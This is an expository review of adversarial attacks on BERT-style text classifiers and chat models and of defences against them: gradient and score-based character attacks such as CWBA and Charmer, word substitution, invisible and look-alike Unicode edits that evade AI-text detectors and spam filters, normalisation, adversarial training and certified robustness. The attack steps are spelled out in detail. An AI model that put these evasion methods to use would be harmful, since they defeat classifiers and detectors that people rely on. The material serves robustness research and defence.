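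Chinese BERT mostly avoids the problem, because each Chinese character is its own token. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, used gradients to adjust the characters' vectors, then replaced each vector with that of the nearest real character. Their search minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

where e* is the change to the vectors, x′ is the resulting text, g is low when the classifier is wrong, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps most vectors so close to their starting points that the characters stay the same. On news headlines, the attack cut accuracy from 91.8% to 0% by changing 1.6 characters on average. Replacing two characters at random succeeded only 4% of the time.

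But a Chinese character often has its own meaning, so replacing one can be more like replacing an English word. In one headline about a robbery, a single edit changed the murdered "female owner" of a shop to "owner Yu". This changed the facts of the story, but society news was still the correct label. The classifier changed its label from society news to entertainment. Yu is a celebrity's name that appeared only in entertainment news in the training data.

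### Replacing pieces inside a word

CWBA, short for "character-level white-box attack", brings gradients back for models that read word pieces. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, noticed that swapping one piece for a similar one often amounts to changing a letter or two. If "dallas" consists of da, ##ll and ##as, replacing ##ll with ##11 produces "da11as". The attack works as follows:

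1. Compute the gradient at every piece and rank the words by its average size. Attack the top two words first, then add more, up to 15, until the label changes.
2. Split each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if BERT would keep it whole. The first piece is the longest one available in the first half of the word, and the last is the longest in the second half. The ordinary tokenizer splits whatever remains.
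3. Keep the first and last pieces, and search for replacements for those in the middle.
4. Join the pieces into a word and run the classifier on the new text.

Step 2 is necessary because BERT will usually split a misspelt word into several pieces anyway. The search should start from a similar split.

Step 3 uses the same relaxation as Gumbel Attack, but mixes all the word pieces in the vocabulary instead of characters. BERT receives the weighted average of the pieces' vectors, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each piece's weight. A mixture could fool BERT even if no single piece would, so the search also computes the loss using only the highest-weighted piece.

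Without further limits, the search could replace ##ll with any piece at all. CWBA therefore minimises

L = L_attack + 0.1 L_visual + 2 L_length

The first term falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. For the visual penalty, Liu and colleagues drew every piece in Helvetica, turned the pictures into vectors with an image-recognition network, and measured the distance between the old and new vectors. The length penalty is the difference in the number of characters between the old piece and the mixture's weighted average. For example, if a mixture replacing a two-character piece gives a weight of 0.6 to ##ll, 0.3 to ##11 and 0.1 to a five-letter piece, its average length is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, so the penalty is 0.3.

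On AG News, CWBA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% with an average of 17.3 character edits per item. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy slightly further, to 2.4%, but raised the average number of edits to 37.8. Choosing the words at random left accuracy at 54.2%, which means that much of the attack's strength comes from finding the right words.

Liu and colleagues count only 6.1 queries to the model per item for CWBA, compared with 319 for DeepWordBug. CWBA needs more computation than this suggests, because the count apparently leaves out the gradient calculations, which can take 300 rounds per search.

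CWBA also faces the re-splitting problem that affected prefixes made of word pieces. The tokenizer split 31.2% of the attacked words differently from how the search had split them, but most of the new splits still fooled the classifier, and Liu and colleagues put the resulting failures at only 3%. A stricter limit is that CWBA can produce only misspellings whose parts are already in the vocabulary.

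### Searching without gradients

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the other route with Charmer, which needs only the classifier's output scores. Charmer first puts a blank slot before, between and after all the characters of a text. "Hello" then has 11 positions, and a text of L characters has 2L + 1:

·H·e·l·l·o·

Every edit now consists of putting one symbol in one position and removing the leftover blanks.

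| Edit | Position | Old symbol | New symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 11 | blank | o | Helloo |
| Deletion | 6 | l | blank | Helo |
| Replacement | 4 | e | a | Hallo |

A prefix is a special case in which every edit fills a slot in front of the original text. Trying every combination of edits is impractical, so Charmer makes one edit at a time:

1. Put a space in each position in turn, or remove the space if there is one already. Run the classifier on each version and record the loss.
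2. Keep the 20 positions where this raised the loss most.
3. Try every character of the alphabet, and the blank, at each of those positions.
4. Apply the edit with the highest loss. If the label is now wrong, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the edited text.

The loss is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the correct one, so it is positive when the attack succeeds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed up to 10 edits per text, or 20 on AG News, where the texts are longer. For each dataset, they used only characters that occurred in it, which gave 55 for SST.

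For the 88-character review about human nature, step 1 takes 177 runs of the classifier and step 3 takes 20 × 56 = 1,120. Trying every character at every position would take 9,912. Testing only 20 positions appears to lose few successful attacks. On SST, where a review has 214 positions on average, keeping more than 20 barely raised the success rate, while choosing 20 at random did much worse. More than a thousand runs per edit is still a lot for an attacker who has to send each input to somebody else's server.

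One successful Charmer attack changed "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" to "it 's a %harming and often affecting journey". A person can easily guess the intended word, but BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so the model receives a percent sign followed by "harming", which is far more negative than "charming". Another attack changed the name "nolan" to "no$an", which the tokenizer splits into "no", a dollar sign and "an". Inserted punctuation marks and symbols were the most common edits in every dataset, so much of Charmer's success probably comes from breaking words apart.

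Abad Rocamora and colleagues also built a gradient-based version, which was faster but less effective. It gives every candidate text a weight, feeds the classifier a weighted average of their vectors, and adjusts the weights to raise the loss. On SST, it succeeded on 97.52% of reviews with 2.68 edits on average, compared with 100% and 1.47 edits for the standard version. On AG News, it succeeded on 86.94%, compared with 98.51%. Measuring the loss directly seems to work better than following a gradient through averages that don't correspond to any actual text.

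### Comparison with word substitution

Most attacks on BERT replace words instead of characters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores. It deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect those scores. For each important word, it uses word vectors designed to group synonyms to find up to 50 possible replacements. It discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's overall vector too much. If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler uses the one that best preserves the sentence's vector. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the original label's score and moves to the next word.

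BERT-Attack takes its candidates from a language model's predictions for each position instead of a list of synonyms. TextGrad, introduced by Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) in *TextGrad*, does the same but uses gradients to choose among them. It writes the attacked text as

x_adv = (1 − z) ∘ x + z ∘ s

where x holds the original tokens, s holds the replacements, and z is 1 at the positions to change and 0 elsewhere. The search lets z and the choice of replacement take fractional values, adjusts them with gradients, and then samples real replacements. It also penalises text that a language model finds improbable.

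Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all these attacks on the same BERT classifiers. The table includes the search Pruthi's group used in 2019 to test their word recogniser, but here the search ran without a recogniser.

| Attack | What it changes | SST success | SST edits | AG News success | AG News edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 100% | 1.47 | 98.51% | 3.68 |
| Pruthi's search | Characters | 90.94% | 2.22 | 90.02% | 6.25 |
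| DeepWordBug | Characters | 81.39% | 3.74 | 60.51% | 11.75 |
| CWBA | Pieces inside words | 72.92% | 8.55 | 86.72% | 15.71 |
| TextFooler | Words | 95.16% | 17.17 | 78.98% | 53.18 |
| TextGrad | Words | 94.04% | 21.61 | 85.85% | 55.38 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 69.57% | 12.19 | 29.90% | 20.66 |

Charmer had the highest success rate on both datasets and made the fewest character edits. But Pruthi's search succeeded about 90% of the time, even though it followed stricter rules. Its main drawback was that it took 49 seconds per AG News item, compared with 9 for Charmer.

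Small differences between success rates mean little here, because the rates depend heavily on the classifier and the settings. On SST, Hou and colleagues measured success rates of 82.8% for TextFooler and 86.4% for BERT-Attack, the reverse of their order in the table. Liu and colleagues' results for CWBA on AG News amount to a success rate of about 97%, ten points higher than in the later test. Differences in set-up are much less likely to explain why the word attacks made so many more character edits than Charmer.

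Charmer also works on chat models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each review into a prompt that asked whether it was positive or negative, and compared the probabilities the model gave each answer. The attacker could edit only the review. Because these models take a lot of compute to run, they used a fast version of Charmer that tries new characters at only one position per round. Against Llama 2-Chat 7B on SST, Charmer succeeded on 95.47% of reviews with an average of 2.55 edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.79% with 20.91. Against Vicuna 7B, the success rates were 91.89% for Charmer and 64.04% for TextFooler. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

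The edits transferred poorly to other models. On AG News, at most 9.77% of the attacks found on one model also worked on another. The highest rate overall was 55.48%, when RoBERTa was given sentence pairs that Charmer had edited to fool BERT. TextFooler's attacks transferred about as poorly. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore do much worse than the table suggests.

### Do the attacks preserve meaning?

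Edit distance favours character attacks by construction. Replacing "film" with "movie" takes five character edits but changes only one word and keeps the meaning. Counting words is fairer to TextFooler. In their own tests on BERT, Jin and colleagues changed 16.7% of the words in film-review sentences averaging 20 words and 22% in news items averaging 43, or about three and nine words respectively. A Charmer edit usually affects one word, or two if it adds or removes a space. By this rough count, Charmer still changes less of the text, but the gap shrinks from more than tenfold to about two- or threefold.

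Fluency scores have the opposite bias. Perplexity is higher for text that is less predictable to a language model. GPT-2's perplexity is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", so the typo raises it far more than the word change that reverses the verdict. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use this example to warn against judging attacks by perplexity.

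It matters more whether a reader would still choose the original label. Word substitutions can fail this test badly. In one sentence pair from the comparison, the first sentence begins "The new rights are nice enough" and the second is "Everyone really likes the newest benefits". TextGrad and BERT-Attack both changed "likes" to "hates", and TextFooler changed "Everyone" to "Nobody". Each time, the classifier switched from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is arguably the correct label for the edited pair. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the TextGrad paper found that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

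The largest study of human readers had more mixed results. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people labelled film and service reviews that nine word-level attacks had altered. They gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the originals. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 points of the 28.14% failure rate, because people also disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 11% of the originals.

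The results also varied widely between attacks:

| Text shown to participants | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.78% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their replacements from a language model, which can easily produce an opposite because "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences. With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to guessing. TextFooler's reviews, however, were not significantly harder to label than the originals. This roughly agrees with Jin and colleagues' own smaller test, in which people's labels for the original and attacked film reviews matched 92% of the time. It is therefore unfair to dismiss all word-level attacks because some change the label.

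Readers can notice that a text has been altered even when its label is unchanged. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer. The researchers left out character attacks because they considered them easy for people to spot and for spell-checkers to reverse, so the study offers no direct comparison with those attacks.

Separate evidence on character attacks is mixed. In a small test, three judges correctly labelled 90.3% of clean AG News items but only 80.8% of those altered by CWBA. They could restore 82.4% of the altered words. The drop of 9.5 points is larger than the drop for TextFooler in Dyrmishi's study, which used different texts and readers. CWBA makes many edits, and one altered review includes the phrase "still robk with six riigs, bacy!!!".

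Charmer's one or two edits per film review should be much easier to read past, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues report no test with human readers. They used an automatic similarity score, which on SST averaged 0.90 for Charmer and 0.82 for TextFooler. Changing a single character can also remove an important word. To fool BERT on another sentence pair, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched". A reader may well miss that the original said "not", and without it the sentence means the opposite.

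### Arabic encoders in 2026

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) found in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* that the relative strength of character and word attacks also depends on the model. They tested five BERT-style encoders on classifying Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Three were trained mainly on Arabic text, while the other two, mBERT and XLM-T, cover many languages. One attack added diacritics, the vowel marks Arabic writers usually leave out, and another replaced letters with similar-looking ones. A third replaced important words with suggestions from AraBERT, and a fourth paraphrased the whole tweet.

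| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Added diacritics | Look-alike letters | Replaced words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 0% | 81% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 17% | 71% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 48% | 48% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 73% | 50% | 11% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 86% | 60% | 14% |

Character edits hurt AraBERT's performance far more than word replacements did, but the reverse was true for MARBERT. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT was more robust to character edits because its pretraining data included tweets in many dialects and mixed scripts. AraBERT was pretrained mainly on formal Arabic.

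These character attacks did not pick out the most important letters, so a search like Charmer's might do more damage with fewer edits. They also altered a large part of each text, with the diacritics alone amounting to a change of 15% for AraBERT and 28.5% for MARBERT. Wrong diacritics can turn an Arabic word into a different one, so some attacked tweets may have lost their original meaning. Deleting all diacritics before tokenization could undo the diacritic attack, but it would not help against the look-alike letters, which reduced AraBERT's accuracy to zero.

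## How the defences held under stronger attacks, 2024–2026

The Charmer attack fooled an undefended BERT classifier with only one or two edits per film review. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested it against the two defences that had seemed to solve the problem of misspellings. The word recogniser from Pruthi's group corrects the spelling before the text reaches BERT, and the encodings from Jones's group give a word and most of its typos the same code.

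### The retest of the recogniser and the encodings

The attacks on SST came in two rounds, one under the strict rules of the 2019 and 2020 papers and one without any rules.

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack success, old rules | Attack success, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 92.43% | 96.65% | 100% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 88.53% | 70.34% | 100% |
| BERT with the encodings | 83.94% | 0.96% | 100% |

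Under the old rules, the encodings worked almost exactly as Jones's group had promised. The recogniser did much worse than in the tests by Pruthi's group. Charmer's attacks succeeded 70.34% of the time, leaving about 26% of reviews correctly labelled, compared with up to 68% after two edits in the earlier tests. Charmer could make up to ten edits, although it averaged about two, and it could use any letter, not only those on neighbouring keys. One of its edits changed "astounding" to "antounding", which the recogniser "corrected" to "annoying".

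Without the rules, Charmer fooled both systems on every review they had labelled correctly. It needed an average of 1.28 edits against BERT with the recogniser and 1.47 against BERT alone, so the recogniser may have made the attack slightly easier. The recogniser can wrongly correct a harmless typo to a real word with a strong meaning.

To find out which rules mattered, Abad Rocamora's group lifted them one at a time and kept the rest.

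| Rule lifted | Success against the recogniser | Success against the encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| First letter off limits | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Last letter off limits | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Short words off limits | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| One edit per word | 74.09% | 5.46% |

Lifting the rules on short words and repeated edits made little difference. Lifting any one of the other three removed most of the protection, and lifting the rule on lowercase letters removed nearly all of it. That rule had also kept out spaces, which are a particular problem for defences that handle each word separately. The recogniser turned "ch rming" into "cold running", and the encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing".

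This does not contradict the exact accuracies that Jones's group calculated, because those covered only the permitted typos. But a guarantee is of limited use if an attacker can get around it by inserting a space.

Results on three datasets of text pairs followed the same pattern. Charmer succeeded against the encodings on at most 3% of pairs under the old rules, but on 57% to 97% once it could use other characters. The 57% comes from a small dataset on which the encodings reduced clean accuracy to 48.74%, worse than always giving the same answer. The recogniser still helped slightly on a question-answering dataset, where the attack without rules succeeded on 86.38% of pairs, compared with 97.68% for BERT alone.

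### Whether the new edits are fair

The case for lifting the rule on lowercase letters is strong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that real attackers already insert and delete spaces, and that most people can easily read "it's a ch rming and often affecting journey".

The rule on first and last letters is better justified, because readers rely on those letters and changing them can produce another word, as when deleting one letter turns "charming" into "harming". Some of Charmer's other edits also produce different words. It changed "nolan" to "no an", which is harmless in a film review, but its change from "not" to "Got" in a sentence pair removed the negation.

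A rule against creating new words would be a reasonable compromise. It would still allow "asto nding" but not "no an". *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) adopts such a rule from earlier work to train the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and reports that the rule is especially useful for training on attacked captions. The retest of the recogniser and the encodings did not include this kind of rule, so the attack's success rate under one is unknown. It would probably be high, because many of the successful edits only broke a word into fragments.

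The retest also put the defences at a disadvantage because Abad Rocamora's group describe no attempt to adapt them to the new edits. Someone could train the recogniser on words with spaces in them. Adapting the encodings would have a bigger drawback. To make first-letter edits harmless, the encodings would have to give "charming" and "harming" the same code, and the classifier could then no longer tell the words apart.

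### Training on characters and training on words

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of its input, so it does not require guessing the intended word. In HotFlip, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 69%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later tried it on BERT, using a stronger training attack and the TRADES objective.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced TRADES, divides a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs are already wrong before the attack. Others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between labels that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has one term for each part and minimises the average over the training texts of

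L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean text x with its correct label y. In the second, x′ is any text the attacker could make from x, and p(x) and p(x′) are the probabilities the classifier gives to the labels before and after the attack. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

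The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose a classifier gives a positive review a 90% probability of being positive, and the worst permitted edit lowers this to 60%. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.1), or 0.31. With β = 1 the total is 0.42, even though the predicted label has not changed. If the edit left the probability at 90%, the divergence would be zero. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label, so it rewards the classifier for giving similar answers to similar texts, even when those answers are wrong.

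Finding the worst edit exactly would take too long, so an attack searches for it during training. Abad Rocamora's group trained some classifiers with Charmer, limited to one edit, and others with TextGrad, which replaces words. They trained each kind five times from different starting points, with one pass through the SST training data each time, and tested the classifiers with one-edit Charmer and with TextFooler.

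| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one character edit | Success of word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With character attacks | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With word attacks | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character attacks greatly improved robustness to character attacks but had no effect on robustness to word attacks. The share of reviews misclassified before any attack rose from about 8% to 13%, while the share that one edit could cause to be misclassified fell from 59% to 18%. Accuracy under attack therefore roughly doubled, from 33% to 69%.

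Training on word attacks lowered clean accuracy more than twice as much, and the word attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Abad Rocamora's group say that it also made the classifiers more vulnerable to character attacks, but the evidence is thin, because the rise in attack success from 64.02% to 67.34% is smaller than the variation between the five runs. The training didn't help against character attacks, though. Clean accuracy and accuracy on character-edited text both rose for about 400 training steps, then began to fall as accuracy against TextFooler improved.

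The 20.34% for the retrained classifier is not directly comparable with Charmer's 100% success rate against the recogniser, because the recogniser faced up to ten edits and the retrained classifier only one. A rough comparison at one edit still suggests that adversarial training was a much better defence. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits against the recogniser, so at least 72% of its successes must have needed only one. How the retrained classifier performs against two or three edits is unknown, and it was tested with the same attack used in training.

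*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) offers a possible reason why the two kinds of training transfer so badly. It compared the vectors of clean and edited sentences and found that most word edits stayed close to the clean sentences, while many character edits landed far outside the region seen in training. Deleting a letter can break one familiar token into several pieces, though changing a letter's case usually did not. Training that only adds small shifts to the vectors would therefore miss many typos.

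Tao and colleagues had found that word edits moved a text's representation about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens. The results may be compatible, because a typo usually changes more tokens than a word edit does.

*Small Data, Big Noise* proposes adding one real typo for each sentence x in training. Among all the single-character variants z, it picks the one that maximises

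g · (E(z) − E(x))

where E gives a sentence's vectors and g is the gradient of the loss on the clean sentence. This is HotFlip's estimate applied after the tokenizer has split the misspelt sentence again, so it works for models that read word pieces. It also shares HotFlip's weakness: the estimate is linear, and these are the edits that move the vectors farthest.

### Unicode edits against a current encoder

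The character edits in these tests were mostly visible. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, also includes characters that readers cannot see or cannot tell apart from ordinary letters. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested such characters on Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT-large. Like Jev, Laya returns a probability for each permitted answer to a question about a text, but its weights are public.

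Khan and P, who work at Intel, used 566 items with three to 12 possible answers. A language model wrote the texts, and models also supplied the labels. The researchers tested several versions of Laya. The results here are for a version they had trained further on 2,818 synthetic examples. It answered 87.1% of the unaltered items correctly. In each attack, they applied the same fixed kind of edit to every item, without searching for the most damaging letters to change. They then counted how many correct answers became wrong.

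| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width (invisible) space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters, a wide form used in East Asian text | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selector (invisible) after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Zero-width space after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes in 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
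| Cyrillic look-alikes in 10% of letters | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override, which reverses the displayed order | 2.6% |

If the model lost 72% of its right answers, it would be correct on about a quarter of the items. But this attack doubles the number of characters, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can make only a few edits. Charmer did more damage to BERT with one or two edits.

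The loss closely followed the number of extra tokens an edit produced, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 16 kinds of edit. An invisible character inside a word stops the tokenizer from finding the word in its vocabulary, just as a visible one does. Some of the longer texts may also have exceeded Laya's 512-token limit, although Khan and P did not test this for character edits.

Training on noisy text helped little. Khan and P added 761 training examples with typos, capitals, Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the same examples unaltered. The share of correct answers lost to this kind of noise fell by only 5.8 points; the original model had lost 19.1%. On Unicode edits not included in the training, the improvement was 3.7 points.

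These gains are much smaller than the 44 points from training BERT against Charmer. An important reason is probably that Charmer searched for the worst edit to each text during training, while Khan and P fixed their noise in advance, though the experiments also differ in many other ways. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also found that training on random edits barely helped.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about unseen edits in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They trained spam filters on some kinds of altered text message and tested them on others. The protection carried over almost completely between similar edits, such as from one kind of misspelling to another, but was far from complete against look-alike characters. They made the extra training examples from spam in the test set, so familiarity with those messages may explain some of the benefit.

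Their remedy was to combine several filters with different designs and tokenizers, and to block a message if any of them flagged it as spam. An attacker then has to fool all of them with the same edit. However, combining filters also causes more false alarms. If three filters each wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate messages, independently of one another, the combination would flag almost 6%. Salman and colleagues therefore recommend different settings for banking messages and marketing messages.

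Another option is to withhold an answer when the classifier seems unsure. In Khan and P's tests, which used a mixture of Unicode edits and harmless padding, the classifier was less confident about a successfully attacked item than about a clean one 84% of the time. But a confidence threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms gave 15% on new kinds of task and other languages.

A classifier's confidence also becomes less reliable on misspelt text. In *UAT-LITE* (2026), random swaps of 5% of characters cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.0% to 81.6% and widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 6 to 13 points. A version of BERT designed to account for uncertainty did no better under these swaps.

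### What Unicode normalisation removes

A program can often undo Unicode edits before the classifier reads the text. Salman's group showed that this step is needed, because invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on both Android phones and iPhones, although the right-to-left override did not survive.

The standard tool is normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same text into one. Unicode defines canonical equivalence for different ways to encode the same character, such as "Å" as a single code point or as an "A" followed by a combining ring. Its compatibility equivalence also covers variants of a character, such as a "T" in an old German typeface and an ordinary "T".

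Unicode has four normal forms. NFC and NFD apply only canonical equivalence. NFC joins letters to their accents where possible, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace compatibility variants, so NFKC turns full-width letters into ordinary ones.

*Stringalign* (2026) explains that no Unicode normal form converts a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters even when they look identical. NFKC also leaves zero-width spaces in place. A cleaner needs separate steps to replace lookalike letters and delete zero-width spaces.

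| Edit | After NFKC | Extra step that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Ordinary letters | None needed |
| Added accents | Still there | Split accents from letters and delete them |
| Cyrillic look-alikes | Still Cyrillic | Replace them using a table of look-alikes |
| Zero-width spaces | Still there | Delete all invisible format characters |
| The prefix "u^{b" | Unchanged | None of the above |

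Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared NFKC normalisation with a table of look-alike characters as defences for a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 20% of the characters with look-alikes let 41% of AI-written texts evade the detector. NFKC left that figure at 41%, while the table cut it to 2%. The detector was poor, labelling 76.3% of human academic abstracts as AI-written, but that hardly affects the comparison.

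A short table of look-alike characters can work better than a long one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters, again on detectors of AI-written text. The full list replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table only 61.8%, but the full list failed to restore detection. It also made four of the nine detectors falsely flag clean human text as AI-written more often, while the short table had this effect on none. Combined with deleting zero-width characters and applying NFKC, the short table returned detection of texts with look-alikes to 86–104% of its normal level.

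Zero-width characters were easier to remove, and cleaning restored 97% of the affected documents exactly. *Attacking Only Half the Data* concludes that the high success rates reported for Unicode attacks mostly measure whether anyone cleaned the text. That applies to Laya's worst result too, because deleting zero-width spaces would undo the edit that made 72% of its right answers wrong.

Anticipating every trick is harder. Khan and P wrote one cleaner that removed only zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, the Unicode edits in the list they had set aside for designing defences. They finalised its code before testing it on other edits. On unseen Unicode edits, which included soft hyphens, full-width letters and Greek look-alikes, the cleaner reduced the share of correct answers lost only from 34.9% to 23.7%.

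Their other cleaner applied NFKC, deleted all format characters and accents on Latin letters, and replaced both Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. It reduced the loss to 1.5%, with no measurable change in accuracy on clean text. Khan and P wrote this cleaner knowing the full list of attacks, so they treat 1.5% as a best case. However, its main steps are general, and a careful engineer might choose them without seeing the list. The loss with a competent cleaner against new Unicode tricks is probably nearer to 1.5% than to 23.7%, although a new trick could fall outside the cleaner's rules.

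Cleaning the training data as well as the input can be a mistake. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, first cleaned both. The training data included attacked examples, and cleaning them kept the classifier from learning from the attacks. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the input it has to classify.

No cleaner of this kind would change "u^{b", because all four characters are in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols, and every normal form leaves ASCII unchanged. The same is true of most of Charmer's edits, including "%harming" and "ch rming". A stricter cleaner could delete symbols inside words, but this would turn "%harming" into "harming", which is no less damaging. It would also turn "u^{b" into "ub", but an attacker who knew the rule could search for a string of letters instead.

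Adversarial training could in principle help, because it does not depend on recognising forbidden characters. But Abad Rocamora's group tested their retrained BERT only against single edits, and putting "u^{b" in front of a review takes five edits.

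## Proofs that a few edits cannot change the label, 2023–2026

One-edit Charmer failed on about 80% of the reviews that the retrained BERT had labelled correctly, but Charmer doesn't try every edit, so a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that every text within a stated edit distance of the input gets the same label. No attack within that distance can change the label, even if the method hasn't been invented yet or the attacker knows the classifier's weights and has unlimited computing power.

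Jones's group had already calculated exact accuracies for their encodings, but only for typos that followed the group's rules. The certificates published since 2023 cover any insertion, deletion or replacement, with any symbol, anywhere in the text.

Each certificate applies to one text, and its radius is the largest edit distance the proof covers. Certified accuracy at two edits is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is at least two. Only correct labels count, because a classifier that called every review positive would have a certificate for every text at every distance. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy left by any real attack.

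The most obvious way to certify a prediction is to run the classifier on every text within the allowed edit distance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) did this for single edits to AG News items. An item had up to 85,686 one-edit variants, and checking them took about 29 seconds per item with the paper's most accurate classifier. Checking every pair of edits took too long to finish.

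### Voting on shortened copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, avoided this search by changing how the classifier reaches its answer:

1. Make many copies of the text. In each copy, delete every unit (a byte, character or word) independently with probability p.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Output the label that most copies receive.

The score of a label is the probability that a random copy receives it. Suppose the correct label has score s, and an attacker puts k extra units in front of the text. All k disappear from a copy with probability p^k. What remains is then the original text with random deletions, exactly as before the attack, so the correct label wins its old share s of those copies. Even if every other copy gets a wrong label,

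new score ≥ p^k × s

The argument doesn't depend on what the inserted units are, where they go or how the attacker found them, so it covers universal prefixes too.

Replacements need a slightly different argument. If the attacker replaces k units, all the altered places disappear with probability p^k, and the copies of the old and new texts are then identical. The other copies make up 1 − p^k of the total. At worst, all of them had the correct label before the attack and none has it afterwards, so

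new score ≥ s − (1 − p^k)

Huang and colleagues proved that this second formula also holds for any mixture of k insertions, deletions and replacements. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the correct label keeps at least these scores:

| Units changed | All inserted | All replaced, or any mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.505 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

With two labels, the correct one wins if its score is above one half. This text therefore has a radius of six against insertions and five against edits of any kind. An attacker who can only delete units is much weaker, because the wrong label's score can grow from 0.05 to at most 0.05 / p^k, which stays below one half for up to 21 deletions.

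The method protects against insertions and replacements without making any itself, because it only requires similar texts to have many shortened copies in common.

A text of n units has 2^n possible sets of deletions, so the score has to be estimated from a sample. If 3,800 of 4,000 sampled copies get the correct label, the true score is at least about 0.944 with 95% confidence, and the certificate uses that lower figure. The proof is therefore probabilistic, with up to a 5% chance that sampling error makes the certificate too generous.

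The 2023 experiments had only two labels. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to more labels and applied it to text. With several labels, the correct one can win with less than half the copies, as long as it stays ahead of the runner-up. Replacing k units can lower the correct label's score s by at most 1 − p^k and raise the runner-up's score s′ by the same amount. The label is therefore safe if

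s − s′ > 2(1 − p^k)

If a news item scores 0.8 for "sports" and 0.1 for "world", and p is 0.9, the formula certifies four edits. Requiring "sports" to keep more than half the copies would certify only three.

### The price of deleting most of the text

A large radius requires a high deletion rate p. Even if every copy of the original text gets the correct label, p^k must exceed one half, so certifying five insertions with two labels requires p to be above 0.87. If the units are characters, an 88-character film review would shrink to about 11 scattered letters, too few for any classifier to label the review reliably as positive or negative.

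RS-Del suits computer files much better than text, because a file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left after losing 99.5% of them. Huang and colleagues tested it on malware detection at this deletion rate. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the certified accuracy at 128 byte edits was 91%. Trying every possible set of 128 edits would have taken more than 10^308 runs of the detector, while the certificate took a few thousand.

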